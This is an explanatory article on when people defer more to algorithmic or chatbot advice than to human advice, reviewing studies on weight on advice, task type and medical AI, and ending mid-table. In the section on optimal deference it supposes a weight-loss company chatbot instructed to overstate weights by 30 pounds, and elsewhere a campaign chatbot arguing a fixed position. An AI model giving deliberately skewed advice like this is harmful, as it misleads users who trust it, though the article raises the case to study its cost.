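# When people defer more to machine advice than to human advice, and what it means for AI persuasion

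## What it means to defer to a machine

Deference to machine advice is people's tendency to move their judgments and choices toward what a formula, a computer model or a chatbot recommends. Psychologists usually study it by giving some people advice from a machine and others advice from a human, then comparing how far each group moves toward the advice. In some experiments people pass over the machine even when it is the better forecaster, and in others they follow it further than they would follow another person. Asking whether people trust machines in general therefore doesn't help much in predicting how a particular group of patients, voters or employees will respond to a chatbot.

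### Advice and persuasion

Machine advice is any recommendation, estimate or argument that comes from a formula, a trained model or a chatbot, or that the person receiving it believes to come from one. A formula is a fixed rule, often simple enough to apply by hand, such as counting the favorable facts in a file and looking up the odds in a table. A trained model uses a rule that a computer has extracted from past cases, as when a bank's software learns from old loans which borrowers default. A chatbot is a program built on a large language model, which is trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. It answers in sentences, over several turns, and can give reasons and respond to objections.

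In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) define an algorithm broadly enough to include all of these. It takes inputs, runs computations on them and produces an output, which may be a prediction, a probability, a summary or a recommendation. They add that people may rely on language models for different reasons than they rely on other algorithms. This caution matters because in the best-known experiments the machine gave people only a number and could not respond to their objections.

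Deference is a behavior, and it can differ from the trust people report. A driver may complain about a navigation app and still take the turn it recommends. We can observe deference only when the advice differs from what the person would otherwise have done. If a surgeon has already decided to operate and a model then recommends operating, nobody can tell whether the surgeon would have followed the model if it had advised against surgery.

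Persuasion is an attempt to move someone's beliefs or actions toward a position chosen in advance. A chatbot that gives honest advice on whether a mole looks dangerous should base its answer on the mole, whereas one that a campaign has instructed to win votes for a ballot measure will argue for the measure no matter who the user is. Much of the research on advice measures whether deferring made people more accurate, while research on persuasion usually measures how far people moved toward the chosen position, whether or not that brought them closer to the truth. The same chatbot can advise and persuade in one conversation, and the user may not be able to tell which it is doing.

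### Where the question came from

The research began by comparing the accuracy of human and mechanical predictions, long before anyone measured deference. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He looked at 21 facts about each parolee, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offenses, and counted the ones experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every parolee.

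In 1941 Wittman compared a 30-item scale with psychiatric staff in predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were impressionistic, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Across the 343 patients in Grove and Meehl's table, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. Two years later Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted students' grades from only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both of those, plus further test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They did about as well as the equation for female students and worse for male students.

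By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" prediction, in Meehl's sense, means that an expert weighs the facts in the head; "statistical" prediction means that a fixed procedure combines them. In every one of the studies, by the later count, the statistical method did as well as the experts or better. (Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

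Grove and Meehl describe "considerable anxiety in the clinical community" over this finding and a rush of new comparisons, most of which produced the same result. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) trace the idea that people distrust algorithms to this episode, and quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's later description of the clinicians' reaction as "hostility and disbelief". They also point out that such stories became received wisdom decades before anyone tested the distrust in an experiment. The stories are a poor basis for predicting how ordinary chatbot users will behave, because they involve professionals who were told that a formula could do part of their own job better.

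The accuracy finding has held up. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest review comparing the two methods, found that mechanical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical ones across 136 studies of human health and behavior. Grove and Meehl's earlier account, also of 136 studies, reported that 64 clearly favored the formula, 64 were roughly a tie, and 8 favored the clinician. In most of the studies, the clinicians had an advantage because they had more information than the formula did. Their experience and professional training made little difference to their accuracy.

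Nearly half of the studies, then, were ties between the formula and the clinician. Grove and Meehl would still use the formula in those cases because it is generally cheaper, but a clinician who ignores an equally accurate formula loses no accuracy. All of this evidence concerns one kind of task, combining known facts into a prediction that can later be checked. It does not establish that a chatbot answers open questions better than a doctor or a friend does, which would have to be tested for each chatbot and topic.

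### Aversion and appreciation

If formulas are usually at least as good as human judgment, people who want to be right should usually follow them. *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), named the failure to do so and found it especially strong among people who had seen the algorithm make forecasts and err. Four years later, Logg and colleagues coined the term algorithm appreciation for the reverse pattern, in which people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than from other people.

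"Algorithm aversion" is best defined narrowly, as giving machine advice less weight than human advice, or choosing it less often, when the machine advice is at least as good. Sunstein and Gaffe note that writers apply the term to cases where the algorithm is known to be better, where nobody knows which is better, and even where the human is better and people are right to prefer one.

Aversion and appreciation can both be real because the experiments compare the machine with different humans. Often that human is the participant. People who choose their own forecast over a model's may do so out of overconfidence, and might have rejected a human adviser's forecast just as quickly. When the machine is compared with another person, participants' attachment to their own opinion affects both advisers equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, people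 guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, read a piece of advice and guessed again. On average they moved 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. They relied more on the algorithm than on other people, but most on their own first guesses.

The subject of the advice also matters. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends over recommendation software for books, movies and jokes, and contrast this with the weather, where most people have long been comfortable with a computer model. If people in an experiment favor a doctor's recommendation over a computer's, it is hard to call that an error without knowing how good each of them is.

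Researchers call a circumstance like this a moderator, meaning that it changes the size or direction of an effect. Moderators can make an average misleading. Suppose a machine label makes half of an audience move 15 points further toward some advice and the other half move 15 points less. The average effect is zero, but a forecast of "no effect" would be wrong for every person in the audience.

### Reading the numbers

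A few statistical terms come up in nearly all of this research, and confusing them can throw a prediction off badly.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a clear win if the gap was at least as large as that between a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time. That gap is 10 percentage points, or 10 more correct predictions in every 100. It is also a relative improvement of 20%, because 10 is a fifth of 50. A headline that a chatbot "raised support by 20%" could therefore describe a large shift of 20 percentage points or a smaller, relative increase of 20%.

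The effect size d expresses a difference between two groups in units of how much individuals vary. One takes the difference between the group averages and divides it by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. In the weight-guessing experiment the averages were 0.45 and 0.30, and the spread in each group was about 0.36, so

d = (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.36 ≈ 0.42.

A d of 0.42 is a small-to-medium effect by the usual rules of thumb. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly picked person from the algorithm group would have moved further than a randomly picked person from the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Researchers can use d to compare experiments that used different scales, but it doesn't show the size of the shift in the original units. On a 100-point attitude scale, a d of 0.42 is a shift of about 10 points if individual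 answers have a standard deviation of 25, but only about 4 points if the standard deviation is 10.

An experiment tests only a sample of people, so its result would vary somewhat if someone repeated it, and a confidence interval shows by how much. Over many repetitions, the method for calculating a 95% interval captures the true value 95% of the time. The weight-guessing experiment had 202 participants, and its published figures imply an interval of roughly 5 to 25 percentage points for the 15-point difference. The data therefore fit poorly with no effect, but they fit about equally well with an effect of 7.5 points or 22.5 points, so it makes sense to plan for the whole range rather than for 15 points alone.

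Preregistration means that researchers post their plan, including the main analysis and the rules for excluding participants, before they see the data. Without it, they can try several analyses and report the one that worked, sometimes without noticing. Logg and colleagues preregistered their later experiments but ran this first one before they had adopted the practice. In the later forecasting experiments, on the popularity of songs and on romantic attraction, people also relied more on the algorithm. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 0.42.

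### How many people ask

The audience for machine advice is now very large. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on 5,119 U.S. adults surveyed in February, found that about half of adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Good Morning America reported that 33% used them in 2024, but Pew has since reworded the question, so it is more certain that use rose than how much it rose.

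Much of this use amounts to asking for advice. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of adults search for information with a chatbot, 20% ask for medical advice, and one in ten use one for emotional support. Only half of adults use chatbots, so the shares among users are about twice as high, and roughly two in five users have asked a chatbot about their health. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that people use chatbots to help them make diagnoses on their own and to learn more about lab results, and that nearly all of those who ask about health find the information helpful. This doesn't show that they acted on the information or that it was correct.

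The survey also gives a reason to be wary of predicting whether people will use AI from their opinions of it. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and to harm them personally. Yet 54% of them search for information with chatbots, compared with 20% of people aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

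Suppose a county health department wants to offer residents over 65 a chatbot that recommends the shingles vaccine, and asks for an estimate of how many more people will get the shot. Roughly three-quarters of Americans in that age group never use a chatbot, which limits the program's reach. For those who would use it, the estimate depends on whom they would otherwise have asked, how much they already know, and whether they regard vaccination as a matter of fact or a personal choice. It also depends on whether a chatbot has misled them before, and whether this one would contradict their own view or their doctor's. Because the department has chosen the recommendation in advance, the chatbot will be persuading as well as advising. Residents it convinces still have to book the appointment. For a given audience, topic and chatbot, which of these facts would change the estimate, in which direction,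 and by how much?

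## How to measure deference, and against which human

To compare how much more people defer to a machine than to a person, researchers need a way to measure deference. The usual measure comes from a procedure called the judge-advisor system, in which one person (the "judge") has to make an estimate and another person or a machine (the "advisor") offers an opinion on it.

### The judge-advisor procedure

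The judge makes a first estimate alone, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Researchers often pay for accuracy, so that ignoring good advice costs the judge money. They then work out how much of the distance to the advice the judge has covered:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it.

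In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, everyone received the same advice about a man in a photograph, that he weighed 163 pounds. On average, participants moved 0.45 of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 0.30 of the way when it was attributed to other people. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds, 20 below the advice, and moved by these averages would go up 9 pounds to 152 with the algorithm label and 6 pounds to 149 with the human label, a difference of three pounds. The man weighed 164 pounds, so adopting the advice outright would have been more accurate than either final guess.

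Measuring movement as a share instead of in pounds allows comparison between people with different starting points. Someone who goes from 123 to 141 has moved twice as many pounds as the participant who went from 143 to 152, but both have a weight of 0.45.

Judges in this procedure commit to an answer before they see any advice, whereas many people open a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet, so the results may not predict deference in ordinary chatbot use. The formula also works only if the advice is a point on the same scale as the estimate. A health department testing a chatbot that advises residents to get the shingles vaccine would need another measure, such as the change in how likely residents say they are to get the shot.

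### Where the number misleads

The formula gives extreme or undefined weights when the first estimate is close to the advice. A participant who guesses 162 pounds, sees 163 and settles on 165 gets a weight of 3, because they moved three pounds when the advice was one pound away. If they settle on 160 instead, the weight is −2. If the first guess is exactly 163, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had to drop 116 of 2,610 answers for that reason.

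Researchers handle extreme weights differently. Logg and colleagues counted anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Fu and Hanaki kept the negative values. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed weights from −5 to 5, because a person can reasonably end up beyond the advice. Someone who is 70% sure that a painting is Baroque, and learns that an independent adviser is 80% sure, may well become 90% sure, which is a weight of 2, because the two opinions support each other. Cutting the values off at 0 also makes people who moved away from the advice look like people who ignored it. A difference of a few hundredths between two studies may therefore come from the cutoff.

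The average does not show how many people moved toward the advice, which is a bigger problem for prediction. A group average of 0.30 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way to the advice, or that 30 people in 100 adopted the advice fully and the other 70 ignored it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues studied this with 436 American crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). Each participant judged 32 items of one kind: which of two periods a painting came from, which of two cities a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person with certain census characteristics earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider, saw advice next to an icon of a person or a computer, and answered again. The researchers built the advice from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, gave both groups the same advice apart from random adjustments,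 and told everyone that its source was 80% accurate.

Only 34% to 54.5% of responses moved by more than the width of the slider's knob, depending on the task and the icon, and in six of the eight groups most did not. The computer icon raised the share that moved by about 6 percentage points for paintings, cities and incomes, and lowered it by about 6 points for sarcasm. Among the responses that moved, the researchers found no significant difference between the icons in how far they moved. They describe a two-step process in which people first decide whether to use the advice at all (activation) and then how much of it to use (integration). On this account, renaming the adviser leads a few people to use advice they would have ignored, and has little effect on people who would have used it anyway.

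Participants' beliefs about their adviser help explain who changed their answers. Between 62% and 67% of participants thought AI would do better than the average person on paintings, cities and incomes, while 80% favored people on sarcasm. The odds that a participant changed a response were about 28% higher for each standard deviation of stronger belief in their own adviser. This link was less stable than the two-step pattern. In new groups doing the painting task, it disappeared when the researchers said the advice was 65% accurate and reversed when they said it was 95% accurate. People may rely less on their general opinion of machines when they are told how accurate the advice is.

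### Choosing, switching and rating

Some studies measure deference by letting people choose an adviser. The result is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how much of the advice people will use. In their second experiment, Logg and colleagues let 52 students choose whether to get a second opinion on the photograph from an algorithm or another participant, and 39 (75%) picked the algorithm. Those 39 then moved 52% of the way toward the advice, while the 13 who had picked a person moved 41% of the way. With so few people in the second group, that difference could easily be chance. A choice also doesn't show how strong the preference is, so 75% choosing the algorithm is not comparable to a weight of 0.75.

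The two measures can even lead to opposite conclusions. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's preference between human and algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, discuss a disagreement between two lines of forecasting research over whether learning the outcomes turns people toward algorithms or away from them. One line had mostly asked people which forecast they preferred, while the other had measured how far they moved toward the forecast. It helps to check which measure each study used before combining them in one forecast.

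When a question has a few fixed answers, researchers can count how often people switch answers. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, had 48 people answer 20 multiple-choice questions about surviving in the wilderness, with help over instant messages. Half believed the helper was a chatbot and half believed it was a researcher, but an experimenter played both parts from the same script. When the helper questioned an answer, people switched 63.7% of the time if they thought it was a chatbot and 31% if they thought it was a researcher.

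The same people then rated their helper on ten-point scales, and the two groups gave similar ratings for influence and helpfulness. Influence averaged 7.3 in the chatbot group and 6.5 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce with 24 people in each group. Helpfulness averaged 6.7 and 6.8. The only clear difference was that people rated Hugo, the human, better at adapting to their answers, by 7.2 to 5.4. The influence and helpfulness ratings alone would not have revealed the twofold difference in behavior. The label may not be the only cause of that difference, since COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about twelve, and Hugo's wording varied more. Amiot and colleagues also had the helper dispute answers whether or not they were right, so the switching rate shows how easily people gave way but not whether doing so was wise.

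The best measure for a forecast is the one closest to the outcome of interest. A bank needs choice data to predict how many customers will pick an automated adviser from a menu, but it needs something like weight on advice to predict how far those customers will then change their savings rate.

### The same advice under two labels

To find out whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine, researchers have to keep the quality of the advice the same. Logg and colleagues averaged the guesses of earlier participants. Because an average is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully present the same number either as other people's estimate or as an algorithm's output. In the first experiment, one group read that the number was "the average estimate of participants from a past experiment", while the other read that an algorithm had run calculations on the estimates of past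 participants.

They then asked questions that seem less suited to a machine. In Experiment 1B, participants saw how ten songs had ranked on the Billboard Hot 100 in earlier weeks and predicted each song's next position. In Experiment 1C, participants read about a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. Experiment 2 returned to the weight-guessing task, but the human adviser was now one other participant. The table shows the results for everyone who received advice from an assigned source.

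| Experiment | People | Question | Human source | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 202 | A stranger's weight | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | 215 | Rank of songs on a chart | 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | 286 | Romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 102 | A stranger's weight | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

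The gap is between 12 and 16 percentage points every time, which is unusually steady for this kind of research. In Experiment 1A the label also affected people's confidence in their own answer, which rose from 71 on a 100-point scale to 80 after advice labeled as coming from an algorithm and to 75 after advice labeled as coming from people. Participants who were better with numbers relied somewhat more on the algorithm. Age made no difference, but half of the participants were 28 or younger, so this is weak evidence about people over 65.

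People may imagine different advisers even when the advice is identical. They may take "an algorithm" to be something that has processed a lot of data, and "another participant" to be someone guessing from a photograph. That could explain the gap in Experiment 2, where preferring the algorithm would be sensible. It explains the song and dating experiments less well, because the human advice there was labeled as coming from dozens or hundreds of people. The participants were mostly online workers, who may be more comfortable with software than the general public.

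Experts in the field expected the opposite result. For Experiment 1D, Logg and colleagues recruited 119 researchers, largely through the mailing list of a scholarly society for the study of judgment, and asked them to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. The researchers saw the original materials, read how the measure works and what people usually do in such studies, and could win $100 for accuracy. On average, they predicted that participants would give the human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's. Participants had actually given the human advice about 11 points less weight. Senior academics predicted no more accurately than graduate students.

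### Oneself, a stranger, a crowd or an expert

People usually move only about 30% to 35% of the way toward another person's advice. One reason is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Another is overconfidence, which also makes it hard to interpret experiments that compare a machine with the participant's own judgment.

In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues separated people's attachment to their own judgment from their opinion of the machine. The 403 participants were about to estimate where a U.S. state ranked in number of airline passengers, and could earn up to a dollar for accuracy. Half of them chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's estimate or another participant's, and 88% chose the algorithm. The rest chose between the algorithm and their own estimate, and 66% chose the algorithm. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm.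 Their choices differed because people trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's, even though they hadn't yet made it or seen the facts it would rest on.

Both percentages probably overstate the appeal of an ordinary machine. The instructions, which Logg and colleagues adapted from Dietvorst and colleagues, described the algorithm as a sophisticated model built by experienced transportation analysts, but gave no credentials for the other participant. The 22-point difference between the groups is more informative, because both groups read the same description.

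The result can depend as much on which human gives the advice as on which machine does. Logg and colleagues deliberately used ordinary people to make the comparison fair, and warned that people might prefer human experts by a larger margin than they prefer algorithms to their peers. Familiarity with the adviser may also matter. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether a mole in a photograph needed a biopsy, then gave them a model's advice labelled as coming from either AI or a human. The doctors changed about 30% of their answers under each label. The researchers point out that the human was anonymous, whereas a dermatologist who wants a second opinion normally asks a colleague they know and trust.

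The comparison in the evidence should therefore match the choice the audience faces. Residents who would otherwise ask a neighbor about a vaccine are in roughly the position of the people in the table above. Residents who would ask their doctor are in a different position, and applying the 15-point advantage from the weight-guessing experiment to them could produce a forecast that is wrong even about the direction of the effect.

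### ChatGPT against classmates and linguists

Fu and Hanaki ran this kind of comparison with a chatbot. At the University of Osaka, 87 students each read 30 short news articles in Japanese and estimated what percentage of each article a human had written. Humans wrote ten of the articles, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote another ten, and the last ten began with human text and ended with GPT-2's. After making a first estimate, students in one group saw an answer from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and students in the other saw another student's first estimate. The sessions took place in November 2023 and October 2024.

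Students gave an average weight of 0.592 to advice from ChatGPT and 0.326 to advice from fellow students. A weight of 0.592 means they ended up closer to ChatGPT's answer than to their own initial answer, while 0.326 is almost exactly the weight people usually give to human advice. The gap is nearly twice as large as in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. However, the two groups saw different numbers as well as different labels, so some of the gap may be due to ChatGPT's answers.

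Fu and Hanaki found differences both in whether people changed their answers and in how far they moved. About 89% of answers moved after advice from ChatGPT, against 73% after advice from another student. Of the answers that moved, 18.2% matched ChatGPT's advice exactly, against 4.3% for the student's. This conflicts with the finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that the source affects only whether people move. Differences in method can explain some of the disagreement, since Fu and Hanaki counted even the smallest change as movement and did not give both groups the same advice. It is still too early to assume that a machine label never changes how far people move.

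In the December 2024 version of their paper, Fu and Hanaki could compare ChatGPT only with fellow students, which made it easy to conclude that students trusted the chatbot over humans. In 2025 they recruited another 133 students, repeated the ChatGPT condition, and added advice from 11 academic linguists and from students in the earlier sessions. They expected ChatGPT to come out ahead of the linguists, but students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and the earlier students' 0.322. The linguists' weight was still lower than the one ChatGPT received in 2023 and 2024.

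Fu and Hanaki trust the comparison within 2025 more, because both groups went through the same steps that year. They suggest two reasons for the lower ChatGPT figure. In 2025 they asked students before the task, rather than after it, whether AI or people would do better at it, which may have made students more self-conscious about following the machine. Students had also become more familiar with chatbots, with average use rising from 1.2 days a week in 2023 to 3.0 in 2025. Familiarity fits the data only loosely, because use rose steadily while the weight students put on ChatGPT's advice peaked in October 2024, and the figures for 2023 and 2025 were not clearly different.

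The reversal may also be mostly noise. The reported tests appear to treat a student's 30 answers as if they came from 30 different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The paper's regressions account for the similarity among each student's answers, and they imply a standard error of roughly 0.05 for the gap between linguists and ChatGPT. The gap is 0.046 in one direction using the 2025 data and 0.041 in the other using the earlier data. The cautious reading is that students gave linguists and ChatGPT about the same weight, and gave both much more weight than they gave fellow students. The advantage over fellow students is several times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be noise.

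### How much deference is correct

None of these weights is right or wrong in itself. If the goal is accuracy, the best weight depends on how good the adviser is compared with the judge. When neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, it is

best weight = judge's average squared error / (judge's average squared error + adviser's average squared error).

A judge who is as accurate as the adviser should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If the judge is typically off by 20 pounds and the adviser by 10, the best weight is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8.

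By this standard the usual shift of 30% to 35% toward another person is too small. How much accuracy this loses depends on how individual shifts vary around the average. If two people are equally accurate, moving halfway reduces the typical error by about 29%, and moving 30% of the way reduces it by about 24%, so the loss is small if everyone moves 30%. But if three people in ten adopt the advice completely and seven ignore it, the average shift is still 30% and accuracy doesn't improve on average, because the three have swapped their own errors for equally large ones. This is another reason to find out how many people moved at all.

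The same stubbornness does more harm when the adviser is much better. Logg and colleagues told 671 people either that their advice came from one person, picked at random from a pool of 314, or that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. The right weight to give one random person's advice is 0.5, and participants gave it 0.24. The right weight for an average of 314 people is practically 1, since the participant's own guess should count no more than any of the others, and participants gave it 0.34. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell short of the correct weight by 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the person. If the 314 errors were independent and had no shared bias, adopting the average would cut a person's typical error by about 94%, while moving 34% of the way towards it would cut the error by only a third. "Algorithm appreciation" thus means giving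 an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and people who show it may still rely on the machine too little.

In Osaka the advisers were much more evenly matched. Working alone, students were off by about 29 percentage points on average. ChatGPT and fellow students were each off by about 28, and someone who answered 50 every time would have been off by 40. Because both advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, the best weight on either was probably not far from 0.5. Students gave ChatGPT slightly more than that and classmates considerably less. Their average error fell by 3.1 points with ChatGPT's help and by 1.4 with a classmate's.

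Fu and Hanaki attributed this difference to the students' heavier reliance on ChatGPT in the 2024 version of their paper, but mainly to better advice in the 2026 revision. Since the two sources' average accuracy differed by only 0.2 points, the earlier explanation seems to explain more of the difference. The linguists, whose advice received the most weight in 2025, were off by about 31 points. Unlike the students, they weren't paid for accuracy, so this isn't a fair test of their skill. But the students couldn't know how accurate any source was, and could judge only by its reputation.

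The formula has to change when an adviser consistently errs in one direction. Suppose a weight-loss company instructs its chatbot to guess 30 pounds too high. If the chatbot's other errors are still about 10 pounds and the judge's are 20, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 400 / (400 + 100 + 900), or about 0.29. A judge who doesn't know about the instruction and keeps the weight at 0.8 will typically be off by about 26 pounds, compared with 20 if they ignored the chatbot.

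## What kind of question is being asked

The weight people give to machine advice also depends on the question. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, distinguish objective tasks, which involve countable or measurable facts, from subjective tasks, which are open to interpretation and are based more on opinion or intuition. Consumers in their research thought algorithms were better than human experts at analyzing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

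### Money and dating

Castelo and colleagues ran six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they placed four Facebook ads offering financial or dating advice from a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human's ad and 1.6% on the algorithm's. For dating advice, the rates were 2.1% and 0.5%. A strength of this design is that people scrolling through Facebook have no reason to please a researcher. But a click shows curiosity rather than willingness to follow advice, and because Facebook's software decides who sees an ad, the four audiences may have differed.

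The gap depends partly on how someone describes the task. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the same research, describes another pair of ads for algorithmic dating advice. More people clicked when the ad claimed that quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. In a different experiment, participants predicted a stock index with an algorithm's help. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 if they had read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and 0.22 if they had read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. This difference almost disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) among participants who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. Today many people have seen a chatbot write a poem or console a friend, so they may already believe that algorithms can do these things.

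People do not always favor algorithms on objective questions and humans on subjective ones. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave more weight to the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions and did not systematically favor the human ones. The romance result may have occurred because participants were predicting someone else's attraction rather than choosing a date for themselves. Research on medical advice suggests that this difference matters.

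### Medical advice and the unusual patient

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI provider than the same care from a human, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way around. The researchers suggest that this is because of uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is unique about a patient.

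If that explanation is right, people should resist more when their individuality seems more at stake. Longoni and colleagues did find stronger resistance among people who considered themselves more unique. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when participants were deciding for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The effect of deciding for someone else fits the romance result, although Logg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

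Patients may also resist medical AI because they overrate their understanding of doctors. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants found algorithms hard to understand, but they also overestimated how well they understood a human doctor's decisions. On this account, a patient who calls the software a "black box" may know just as little about how the dermatologist decides.

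In three of the medical experiments, participants preferred an AI provider to a human one when the AI had the better record. They compared two providers for a skin cancer screening, an emergency assessment or a pacemaker operation, and answered on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the AI. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reexamined the published averages. When the AI's record was slightly better than the human's, preferences averaged between 4.64 and 5.25. When it was much better, they averaged between 5.48 and 5.97. Participants liked a superior AI less than they liked a human with the same advantage, but the experiments don't show that patients refuse AI.

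In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that better performance or a lower price can outweigh the resistance, and wrote that they had never claimed otherwise. They pointed to an experiment in which people repeatedly chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Researchers can use such choices to calculate how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a provider's appeal. Being a machine lowered a provider's appeal, with an average value of −29.8, and mattered slightly more than accuracy and far more than price.

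The spread around that average was large, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If people's values followed a bell curve, about 28% would have preferred the machine at the same accuracy and price. If a clinic offered patients a choice, a sizable minority could therefore choose the AI even though the average patient would rather see a human.

### Harder questions

People also look for help when a question is hard, which can make them defer more to any adviser. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tested whether difficulty increases deference to machines more than deference to people. In three preregistered experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, saw advice, and then estimated again. The hard photographs showed crowds of up to 5,000, and the easy ones were enlarged corners of the same photographs,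 with as few as 15 people. The advice was labelled either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...", and in the first two experiments it was always the correct answer.

In the first experiment, participants gave about 11 percentage points more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the crowd's. A hard picture raised the weight on the crowd's advice by about 13 points, and raised the weight on the algorithm's advice by 3.6 points more than that. This extra increase was 3.8 points in the second experiment and 3.7 in the third. Each estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, but together they imply an extra increase of roughly 2 to 6 points. For a forecast, the 13-point increase common to both sources matters more than the extra 4 points for the algorithm. Someone with a harder question will probably defer more to a chatbot, but would also have deferred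 more to a group of people.

In the second experiment, each participant saw both labels, and the algorithm's advantage on easy pictures was only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the third, half of the advice was twice the correct number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, by about 11 points when it came from the crowd and 14 when it came from the algorithm, so they weren't following the algorithm blindly.

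Bogert and colleagues note that Logg and colleagues found no effect of difficulty, and that another team found people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. Every question in Bogert and colleagues' own crowd-counting experiments had a correct answer that a computer could plausibly find by counting. A question can also be hard because values conflict, as when a family decides whether to move a parent into a nursing home. The experiments give no reason to expect people to defer more to a machine on that kind of question.

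### Capability and personal treatment

Single experiments like these compare only a few tasks, so researchers have looked for a broader rule using meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by d = 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). When either condition failed, they preferred humans by d = 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63).

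According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the studies covered 93 decision contexts. People tended to favor AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and humans for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. MIT Sloan also lists forecasting sales and estimating a painting's period as tasks where people prefer AI.

The supplement by Qin and colleagues breaks the results down further and gives prediction intervals, which are more useful to a forecaster than confidence intervals for the average. An 80% prediction interval is the range in which the result of a new, similar study should fall 80% of the time. The table shows the results after the researchers removed eight outliers. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

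| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
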